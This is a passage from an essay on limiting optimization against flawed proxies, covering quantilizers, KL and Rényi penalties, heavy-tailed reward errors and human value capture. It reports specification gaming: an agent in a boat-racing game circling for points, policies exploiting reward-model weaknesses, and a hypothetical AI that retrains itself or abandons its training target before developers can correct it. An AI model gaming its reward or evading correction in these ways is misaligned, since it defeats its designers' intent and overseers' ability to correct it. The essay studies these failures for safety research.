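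Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 trades shares, and its baseline is the behaviour of professional traders. If one in a million of the traders' plans would crash the market, the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 plans. But if one in 50 of their plans relies on inside information, the bound is 200%, which provides no guarantee. If those plans are also the most profitable, they fill the whole top 1%, and the quantilizer breaks the law every time.

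Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee. The system can choose only from the n samples, so the probability of any answer rises at most n-fold. The quantilizer gets a somewhat higher proxy score with the same guarantee. When proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, the top 1% average 2.67, while the best of 100 samples averages 2.51.

In Gans's example with three answers, a quantilizer can do well or badly depending on q. With q = 0.5, it picks the good answer A 96% of the time and the bad answer C 4% of the time, for an average acceptability of 0.88. That is higher than the acceptability under any KL penalty in the earlier table. With q = 0.1, acceptability falls to 0.80, and with q = 0.02, the quantilizer always picks C, so acceptability falls to 0.40.

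### Choosing q

How small q should be depends on how much harm the proxy misses. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden reward that the designer did not specify. If the hidden reward is never positive and lowers the baseline's average true performance by at most k, the quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The table applies this bound to proxy scores that follow a standard normal distribution.

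| Average hidden loss of the baseline | q = 1 (imitation) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.37 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.65 | 1.67 | −6.63 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.75 | −7.33 | −96.63 |

A designer who thinks k is 0.001 would choose a q of 0.01 or less. If k is really 0.1, this choice lowers the guaranteed performance from 0.75 to −7.33. These are worst cases, and actual performance could be much better.

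Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee of this kind, and Carey restates the result. In the worst case, all the hidden harm falls on the action whose probability the agent has multiplied the most. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest multiplier, and applying that multiplier to other actions doesn't weaken it. The agent gets the highest proxy score by applying the multiplier to the highest-ranked actions first, which is what a quantilizer does.

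The guarantee weakens if actions can also have hidden benefits. Suppose that 1% of the baseline's actions bring a hidden benefit of 990 and the rest a hidden loss of 10. The baseline's average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer whose top 1% leaves out the beneficial actions loses 10 every time. Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximization, because a maximizer can lose no more than that limit.

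Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In another, a car was supposed to reach its goal quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game with a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that scores points indefinitely. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers.

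The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. In the hopping robot task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but larger values of q helped little. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem applies to.

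### Many small choices

A quantilizer that makes many decisions can drift far from its baseline. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and at each one chooses from the better half of what a person might do. Each step at most doubles the probability of an action, but the probability of the whole sequence can rise by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. MIRI accordingly lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

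The designer can instead apply the quantilizer once, to complete plans. This restores the bound but leaves much less room for improvement, because choosing the best 1% of year-long plans is only mild selection when spread over a year of decisions. The designer also needs a baseline for complete plans, which a person's typical behaviour at each moment doesn't automatically provide.

Yudkowsky worried that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any good enough plan, might build a maximizer. A quantilizer might too, but Taylor's work shows that the probability is at most 1/q times the baseline probability. If one in a billion human plans for filling a cauldron involves building a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan with probability at most one in ten million.

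### How a KL limit can fail

A KL penalty measures a policy's average distance from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this allows the policy to change the probabilities of very rare outcomes by large factors. In the paper, the proxy reward U is the sum of the true utility V and an error X. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a distribution with Pr(X > t) = t⁻² is heavy-tailed.

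Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed reward. Some change to the distribution raises the average reward by as much as one likes, at a KL cost as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs the change as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above it to c/t, where c is the desired gain.
2. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because each of these outcomes scores above t.
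3. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) × log(1/Pr(X > t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose that the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t above 1. Rewards above a million then average two million and occur with probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ increases the average reward from 2 to about 22, while the new distribution has a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats from the original.

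| Threshold | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average reward | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 20 | 0.08 |
| One million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 |
| One billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0.0000002 |

If the reward instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, raising that average by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 17 nats, and a divergence of 0.00015 nats could raise it by only 0.017. The second theorem covers light-tailed quantities like this one. A limit on KL divergence bounds how much their average can rise, and that bound shrinks to zero as the limit does.

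The third theorem extends the result to language models. A language model builds its text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any desired change in the distribution of rewards, some policy produces it. If errors make the reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, a model can earn an enormous average reward without being any more useful. In the middle row of the table, it would answer 99,999 of every 100,000 prompts as before and the remaining one with a text that the reward model overrates by millions.

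This is what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, since average utility only fails to improve. But the first theorem also applies to harm. If the starting policy has a tiny chance of enormous harm, and the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed, a policy with a small KL divergence from it can do a great deal of harm on average. In the example, the KL limit allows the probability of an event to rise from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to at most one in ten billion.

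Training won't necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence would more likely keep growing, and true utility might grow with them. They think failure is more likely when developers keep the KL divergence fixed. Once the average reward is large, the policy can gain more reward by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

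Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this failure but can introduce another. For example, a trading system's profits really are heavy-tailed, and under such a limit the system has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Their fourth theorem gives conditions under which a KL penalty works. If the true utility V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. With a penalty coefficient of β, the multiplier exp(U/β) from Gans's example splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the error's factor doesn't affect selection for utility. If both follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.5, each rises by 2 on average at a total KL divergence of 4 nats, so half of the proxy's increase is an increase in true utility.

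### Accepting anything above a threshold

The last two theorems concern an agent that picks at random among the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues suggest this agent as a model of a satisficer. It is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of options that pass, so the harm bound still applies. The theorems describe how much good the selection does.

If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average utility of accepted options back to the baseline. This happens because almost every option with an extreme score has an extreme error, so the score is almost no evidence about utility. If utility has no upper limit and the error is independent with a tail that falls faster than any exponential, as in a normal distribution, average utility rises without limit as the threshold rises.

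The table compares heavy-tailed and light-tailed error for options whose true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The heavy-tailed error has the t⁻² tail from the earlier example, and the light-tailed error is standard normal.

| Share of options accepted | True utility with heavy-tailed error | True utility with normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 39% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 17% | 0.84 | 1.05 |
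| 8% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2.80 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an agent that accepts the top 17% gains four times as much as one that accepts the top 1%. Satisficing therefore helps a lot here, but only if the threshold is well chosen. An exponential error falls between the two cases. If its average is 1, the utility of accepted options levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

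### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards given by two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The smaller model's rewards looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's on the written texts. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier, though one estimate was consistent with a light tail.

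Random samples seldom contain the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Making the model produce it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. That many nats would be enough to pick the best of several hundred thousand ordinary answers. The search therefore found no way to raise the reward with as few nats as in the t⁻² example, though a better search might.

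Light tails are not enough to make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues infer that errors probably depend on quality, based on the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. For example, a reward model may overrate long answers, even though answers get worse as they keep getting longer.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the failure arises only because the error depends on true utility. True utility follows a standard normal distribution. For options with a utility between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. For all others, it is zero. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of utility, and its errors are light-tailed. But among options that score above 6, mediocre ones with a large error outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. Kwa and colleagues say the average utility of accepted options approaches zero as the threshold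 rises. It actually approaches 1, because among the noisy options, those with utility near 1 need the smallest errors to pass, but with either limit, stricter selection stops producing better options.

### Penalizing large changes in probability

A KL penalty fails in the t⁻² example because a ten-million-fold increase in the probability of a rare event barely raises it. Chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to such increases. It is the sum of P(x)²/Q(x) over all outcomes x, minus 1, where Q is the old distribution and P is the new one. It is about 100 in every row of the table of thresholds, while the KL penalty falls almost to zero.

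Limiting chi-squared divergence also limits harm directly. By a standard inequality, average harm can rise by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of harm under the starting policy. If that variance is 4 and the divergence is 0.25, average harm rises by at most 1. The designer doesn't need to know how the proxy is wrong, but the variance must be finite. If harm has a t⁻² tail, the variance is infinite, so even this penalty gives no guarantee.

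Rényi divergence covers a range of measures between KL divergence and the quantilizer's limit. For an order α greater than 1, it is

(1/(α − 1)) × log Σ Q(x) × (P(x)/Q(x))^α

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any probability has risen. For a quantilizer, this logarithm is at most log(1/q).

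*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under such a limit. This policy discards answers with a reward below some threshold t and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by a factor proportional to (reward − t) raised to the power 1/(α − 1). At order 2 (α = 2), which Huang and colleagues use in a method for training on preferences, the factor is proportional to the reward above the threshold. At very high orders, the power approaches zero, so all the remaining answers get nearly the same factor, as in a quantilizer. Under a KL penalty, the factor instead grows exponentially with the reward.

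Zhang and colleagues also prove that a Rényi limit puts a finite ceiling on the average reward if the probability of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy-tailed rewards, such as those with θ = 0.5, but not power laws like t⁻². The ceiling applies to the proxy reward, so it does not show that true quality improves. The same proof would limit the average of any quantity whose tail falls this fast, including harm.

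They tested the idea by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and scoring its answers with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. With the eighth power, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004. Under a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off.

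They saw a similar difference when they trained a model to produce token sequences that exploit a reward model's weaknesses. With the KL penalty, the exploited model's scores kept rising while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both models' scores rose and then leveled off.

These experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient throughout, but for any given policy change, Rényi divergence of a higher order is at least as large as KL divergence, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty as well as a differently shaped one. The first experiment also used rewards designed to be heavy-tailed, and both experiments used another reward model in place of human judgement.

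Designers also have to choose what the limit applies to. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that limiting changes in an agent's actions can be ineffective and proposed limiting changes in how often it reaches each state of the world instead. For example, a driver who copies a careful colleague for an hour and then turns off a cliff has changed very few actions but ends up in a very different state. But the theorems about heavy tails also apply to a KL limit on states.

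### When to stop

Another way to limit optimization is to stop before raising the proxy further would lower the true objective. A geometric argument shows when it is safe to continue. Suppose an agent's true reward and its proxy are both weighted sums of how often it visits each state. Each then defines a direction in which changes in behaviour raise that reward fastest. If the designer knows the two directions differ by at most 30 degrees, any change less than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

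At first, the agent may be able to move straight in the proxy's direction, but the limits of what is possible later force it to turn. If it can improve the proxy only by moving 50 degrees away from the proxy's direction, the true reward still rises by at least 0.17 per unit of change. At 70 degrees, the proxy still rises by 0.34, but the true reward may fall by 0.17, so the agent should stop. The designer can calculate this stopping point without knowing the true reward, but must know the 30-degree angle between it and the proxy.

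Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI don't have this kind of knowledge. They rely on results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi about the discrepancy between a proxy and a goal, meaning the proxy score minus the true value. Here the options are possible trained models, and training increasingly selects those with high proxy scores. What happens depends on whether the discrepancy or the goal has the heavier tail:

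- If the goal has the heavier tail, optimization remains useful, and the effect is benign.
- As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier, the correlation among the highest-scoring models can fall to zero. This is the weak Goodhart effect, and further optimization achieves nothing.
- With a heavier tail still, the correlation can become negative, so that further optimization lowers the true value. This is the strong Goodhart effect, and in some cases the true value falls without limit.

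The proofs cover only particular families of distributions. A simple example shows why the comparison between the two tails matters. Suppose the proxy score M follows a normal distribution and the true value is M − M²/10. The discrepancy, M²/10, is light-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition, but it outgrows the true value. The true value is 2.5 at a score of 5, zero at 10 and −20 at 20.

Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong effect is a plausible default. Nobody can write down the true goal or measure the discrepancy's tail, and a proxy for complex human preferences omits many things that could get worse. This is a good reason not to assume that the tails are favourable, but it is weaker evidence that they are unfavourable, because an unknown tail isn't necessarily heavy.

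They recommend limiting optimization, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. This is hard to apply because they also hold that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. A developer could still stop when people begin to rate the actual outputs lower, provided that people notice the decline and can reverse it.

### What the designer has to know

The guarantees differ mainly in what they require the designer to know beforehand.

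| Guarantee | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's | None about the proxy's errors |
| A quantilizer's expected harm stays below a chosen level | How much harm the baseline does |
| A chi-squared limit keeps the increase in harm below a chosen level | The variance of harm under the starting policy |
| A Rényi limit keeps the average reward below a known ceiling | How quickly the reward's tail falls, and its scale |
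| A weaker KL penalty keeps raising true utility | Errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, which has no upper limit |
| Stopping early avoids a decline | How far the proxy can differ from the true objective |

The baseline's harm is easier to measure than the proxy's errors, because people can watch what the baseline does. But measuring rare harms takes many observations. If a baseline produces no disaster in N independent trials, the designer can be about 95% confident that its risk is below 3/N per trial. To keep the risk from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 below 1%, the baseline's risk must be below one in 10,000, and showing that takes about 30,000 trials without a disaster. With q = 0.001, it takes about 300,000. Trials can't establish the risk if the harm appears only years later, or if the deployed system faces situations that the trials didn't include.

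The 1/q bound covers any agent that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does, however the agent reaches its decisions. An agent with contextual values would therefore be covered if those values kept its behaviour close enough to what people ordinarily do. Having many values doesn't ensure this, because an agent could have dozens of contextual values and still regularly do something that a person would do once in a billion times.

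## Do people Goodhart their own values?

People often refuse to exploit their own values when they can see what they would lose. They are much worse at resisting when the change is gradual or when somebody else has designed the temptation. This behavior matters here because people are shard theory's main example of agents with contextual values.

### Wireheading and addictive drugs

Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, without any of the activities that normally trigger it. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Some rats pressed it more than 2,000 times an hour. Very few people who hear about these experiments want electrodes of their own, though they would if they simply wanted their reward systems to be as active as possible.

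Turner makes a similar point about addictive drugs. Someone who has never taken heroin can predict that it would feel extremely good and that they would then care less about their family and work. They judge that outcome by their current values, so they stay away from the drug. Turner expects the same reflective avoidance from value-child.

The example refutes the simple theory that learning from reward always produces an agent that wants reward. It is weaker evidence that contextual values keep an agent safe, because some of people's restraint comes from warnings and a lack of opportunity, not from foresight. People who avoid heroin have usually heard what it did to others, the drug is illegal, expensive and widely disapproved of, and surgeons don't offer pleasure electrodes to healthy people.

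### Who would enter the experience machine?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. They would float in a tank, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. In terms of Goodhart's law, pleasure is the proxy, because it usually accompanies friendship and achievement but the machine provides it without them.

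Several philosophers have tested this with surveys. *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports a survey in which first-year philosophy and marketing students each read one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's original, and chose between the machine and reality.

Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in an experiment published in 2010. In his story, which The Chronicle of Higher Education retold, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told one group of students nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

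Weijers tried to remove the advantage of the familiar option instead of reversing it. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and had enjoyed that half far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave people recruited online a similar story in which both lives would be equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, later asked American online workers about a machine that serves one person. He told a separate group that all their family and friends had accepted their own machines.

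| Scenario | Experiment | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | Weijers, 2014 | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown | De Brigard | 24 | 54% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| Already in the machine, really a millionaire | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine more enjoyable | Weijers, 2014 | 77 | 45% |
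| Boris, with both lives equally happy | Rowland | 81 | 90% |
| A machine for one person | Weijers, 2018 | 140 | 58% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | Weijers, 2018 | 101 | 32% |

In the Monaco case, half the students chose to stay in the machine, even though a millionaire's life is presumably pleasant as well as real, so both pleasure and contact with reality favour leaving. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If he is right, some people refuse Nozick's machine only because they don't want their lives to change.

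Weijers's results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the story about Boris than in Nozick's scenario. He attributes 16 points to removing other distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Only the last change deals with the status quo alone, but choosing for a stranger may also reduce its influence if people are less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

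Some of what looks like inertia may be loyalty, since anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine also loses everyone they know. In Weijers's later study, the share who would enter the machine rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends were no longer available in reality. A pleasure score would leave out this kind of attachment to particular people.

The surveys have other weaknesses. De Brigard's groups were small. The 54% who chose reality were 13 students, so the share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused in Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as fear that the machine would malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

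Rowland's result is the best evidence that people value reality for its own sake, because the two lives he described were equally happy. Critics object that he did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. But he asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality indicated that it made no difference. However, even a slight preference for reality is enough to decide between two otherwise equal lives, so the result doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up to stay in reality. The majority who recommended the more enjoyable machine to Boris would apparently not give up a great deal.

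Status quo bias spoils a philosopher's evidence about what makes a life good, but it could help an agent that can't fully trust its own ratings by keeping it close to options it understands. A quantilizer's trusted baseline does something similar. However, the bias favors whatever situation the agent is already in, and many of De Brigard's students said they would stay in the machine.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of people accepted the machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would make them feel much better. The pill doesn't replace the world people perceive, so they give up less by taking it. It is also more like the temptations people actually face.

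### Addiction and superstimuli

A superstimulus is an exaggerated imitation that produces a stronger response than the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The chicks' response worked well until someone presented them with an object unlike anything in their evolutionary past. This is extremal Goodhart, even though Tinbergen found the rod and the chicks did not search for anything.

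People are often in the chick's position. A person's own search can be narrow and still lead to an extreme option, because other people have already searched widely for what that person will choose. Somebody choosing a snack may compare only five or six products, but the manufacturers have tested many recipes and kept the ones that sell. The designers of slot machines and social media do the same with features that keep people playing or scrolling.

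In the earlier calculation about self-checks, an agent that considered 20 plans had a 0.2% chance of adopting a bad one when one plan in 10,000 was badly overrated. If sellers have selected the options so that one in ten is badly overrated, the chance rises to 88%. A self-check that catches 99% of bad options reduces it to about 2%, but sellers will also favour bad options that pass it.

Addiction is harder for the optimist to explain, because many addicted people know what is happening to them. A smoker may sincerely want to quit and still light a cigarette after dinner. Shard theory describes this well, since the craving is strongest around certain cues and the wish to quit is strongest at other times. But this also fits Foster's warning that a protective value may be inactive when it is needed. Smokers who keep no cigarettes at home are trying to solve this problem in advance, much as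 value-child does when he walks away from his friends.

Heroin was cheap and easy to get for American soldiers in Vietnam, and the sociologist Lee Robins found that about one in five became addicted there. Of those men, only about one in twenty became addicted again during their first year at home. Because their addiction depended heavily on the setting, recovery was easier than expected, but their good behaviour before the war was a poor guide to how they would behave in Vietnam.

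### When a measure replaces the goal

Drugs and sweets exploit desires that people already have, but a measure can also change what people pursue. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied what they call surrogation, in which managers act as though a performance measure were the goal it stands for. For example, a company that wants loyal customers may track satisfaction survey scores, and a manager may come to treat a high score as if it were loyalty. This differs from ordinary cheating, in which a manager who begs customers for top marks to earn a bonus may know that the marks mean little.

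Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. In some conditions, participants' pay depended on one measure of a strategy, and in others on several measures of the same strategy. As they had predicted, surrogation was more common with a single measure. They explain this by attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one, so that a manager asks whether the number has gone up instead of whether the strategy is working.

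The result offers some support for giving an agent several values instead of one, because people who use several imperfect measures may remember that none of them is the goal. But the measures can all leave out the same thing. Managers who track customer satisfaction, repeat purchases and complaints may still neglect safety problems that customers haven't noticed.

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a broader process, which begins with an agent whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. An institution or technology then presents a simplified version of those values, usually as a number. Value capture has happened when the agent adopts this version unchanged and it dominates their decisions in the relevant part of life.

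One of Nguyen's examples is a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with a relative of Nguyen's. They would not go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbits, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. He guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was just clearer than anything it competed with. This is a problem for the idea that an agent's many values will keep one another in check. John and Shelley presumably still cared about their friend, but only one of their values came with a number they could look at all day.

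The best-documented case that Nguyen discusses is the magazine *US News and World Report*'s ranking of American law schools, whose effects the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, applicants often visited schools, talked to people and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Some schools specialized in research and others in serving poor communities. The rankings depended mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. Schools that pursued other aims fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most of them switched to pursuing what the rankings measured.

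The schools may have been responding to incentives without changing their values. Nguyen is more interested in the applicants, most of whom seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. This is hard to establish, because employers also look at rankings, and because the sociologists relied partly on online discussions, which may attract the applicants who care most about them. In another of his examples, the United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how much the index left out. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to climb the ranking, though no reward depended on it.

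Nguyen accepts some uses of proxies. Somebody who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether they feel better, and then keep the target, change it or drop it. They are then using the richer value to judge the proxy. This is the human equivalent of collecting new feedback before optimizing further.

Such a review can fail if the measure has also influenced the standard the reviewer uses. Nguyen imagines an academic who still says she values truth and understanding but judges each of her articles by how often others cite it. When she asks whether her work is going well, she looks at her citations and concludes that it is. Turner's reflective agent had a similar weakness, because it used the same world model to evaluate a plan and to check for mistakes.

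People can escape value capture, though sometimes slowly. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts how Nguyen spent about ten years writing for the journals that his profession ranked highest. He became so bored that he nearly left philosophy, and he eventually realized from his boredom that something was wrong. He then gave up the metrics and followed his curiosity.

These cases show that people with many values can let one crude measure dominate, but they don't show how often this happens. The losses are also usually partial. John and Shelley missed some operas and dinners, but if they had been maximizing their step counts, they could have stayed at home and attached their Fitbits to a machine that shakes all day. They still wanted to walk, and their other values limited what they would do for a higher count.

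### Compared with which true values?

We need to know what John and Shelley's values were before we can claim that they had lost sight of them. Perhaps they found out on holiday that they preferred walking to opera. Nguyen's answer draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people try out goals and learn from how their lives go while they pursue them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first aimed for harder and harder climbs, which made him miserable. He then aimed to climb gracefully, and he enjoyed himself. On this view, interest, enjoyment, boredom and dread are evidence of how well a value suits a person.

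This helps with many ordinary decisions, but interest and enjoyment are also proxies. A gambler at a slot machine may be absorbed, and the experience machine would supply as much interest and enjoyment as anyone wanted. If we say these feelings don't count, we are judging them by some further standard.

The blogger nostalgebraist made the general point, which became known as recursive Goodhart's law. To show that optimizing a proxy went badly, a critic has to compare the result with a better standard. But that standard, once written down, is also only an approximation, and optimizing it hard enough would cause the same trouble. Nostalgebraist advises people to move gradually from the present situation and keep checking, rather than try to calculate the best possible outcome and jump straight to it.

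One reply is that a goal can be definite even if nobody can measure it. A donor who wants fewer people to catch a disease knows that bribing officials to hide cases would not help, though it would lower the official count. But the donor probably wants fewer infections to prevent suffering and death, and wants to prevent those for the sake of something broader, such as people living well. The further the donor follows this chain of reasons, the harder it becomes to say exactly what the goal is.

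Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people have no unique set of true values. Values do not appear in a physical description of a brain, so an observer who attributes them to someone needs a model that separates what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Several models can fit the same behaviour, and people's own opinions about which model to use are vague and sometimes contradictory.

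Only 16% of Weijers's students said they would enter Nozick's experience machine, but 55% recommended a machine to Boris. One observer could treat the first answer as what people really value and the second as the effect of a tempting story. Another could dismiss the first answer as status quo bias. A third could conclude that most students had no settled view until they were asked. Choosing between these interpretations requires deciding which influences count as errors, and we cannot do that from the survey data alone.

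Steiner accepts that things can still go wrong. He discusses a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat drove in circles collecting power-ups, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. On any sensible model of the programmers, they wanted it to race. Steiner expects more disagreement about choices far from ordinary life, where similar people might differ or the same person might have reached another view by reading books in a different order.

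This is a problem for both sides. Optimists who say that people remain faithful to their values have to specify which values, and pessimists who say that slightly wrong values lead to disaster are assuming that some values are exactly right. We can judge the worst cases without settling which values are right, because an outcome can be bad under every reasonable account of what people want. A universe full of microscopic smiling faces is bad in this way, but a holiday planned around step counts is not. Most of the evidence about people concerns cases like the holiday, so we can learn little from it about how contextual values would fare at the extremes.

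### Contraception and sweeteners

The standard is much clearer for evolution, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares use it as an example. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It shaped human brains as if reproductive fitness were the target, but people do not generally aim at fitness. They want sex, sweet food, status and company, which tended to lead to surviving children in the environments where these desires evolved.

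New technology then let people satisfy the desires without serving the target. Contraception allows people to have sex without conceiving, and artificial sweeteners provide sweetness with almost no calories. The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the early 1960s to fewer than 2.5, even though many people could afford to raise more. Contraception is one of the causes, because it makes smaller families much easier to choose.

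None of these people had to maximize anything. Most did not search widely either, since a few chemists developed the products and everyone else could buy them. The pessimists infer that an AI system could abandon the target of its training in the same way. It would only have to acquire desires that coincided with the target during training, and then gain access to options that satisfied those desires without meeting the target.

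Contraception, however, gives a couple who want sex and no more children what they want, so it isn't evidence that agents exploit flaws in their own values. It shows that training can produce values that differ from the training target, as with the programmer who wanted diamonds and the agent that also valued cubic zirconia. This offers little comfort to AI developers because, like evolution, they may produce agents that value something other than the target.

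Quintin Pope disputes how much evolution can tell us about AI. Evolution selected genes, which build a brain that learns its values from a lifetime of experience. AI training adjusts the network itself, so developers have more direct influence over what it learns. Pope also points out that modern people learned to like modern foods by eating them, rather than by carrying over a fixed set of values learned in the ancestral environment. Developers can also notice an unwanted behaviour and retrain a system within weeks, whereas natural selection needs many generations to respond to contraception.

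These are good reasons not to treat evolution as a forecast, but the outcome it illustrates is still possible, because developers can correct a behaviour only if they notice it and still control the system. The size of the loss is also uncertain. The human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion, so in reproductive terms people have not been a disaster so far. More than half of that growth came after the contraceptive pill was introduced in 1960. But birth rates are still falling, so it is too early to know whether this success will last.

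### What human restraint depends on

People have mostly shown restraint while considering few options, changing slowly and living among others who can object. An AI system may lack all of these protections. A person deciding how to spend an evening compares a handful of possibilities, while Bakshi and Bose's simple robot planner compared 256 plans at every step. Familiarity with their options also helps people. They know heroin is dangerous because others took it first, but a system that invents a new kind of plan may have no earlier cases to learn from.

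Slow change gives people time to notice mistakes. Somebody who wanted to get rid of their capacity for boredom could not do it quickly, and would probably have second thoughts before they finished. After ten years, Nguyen could still tell from his boredom that something was wrong, because his ambition had not removed his capacity to be bored. An AI system that could retrain itself might lose its equivalent of boredom before it could act on it.

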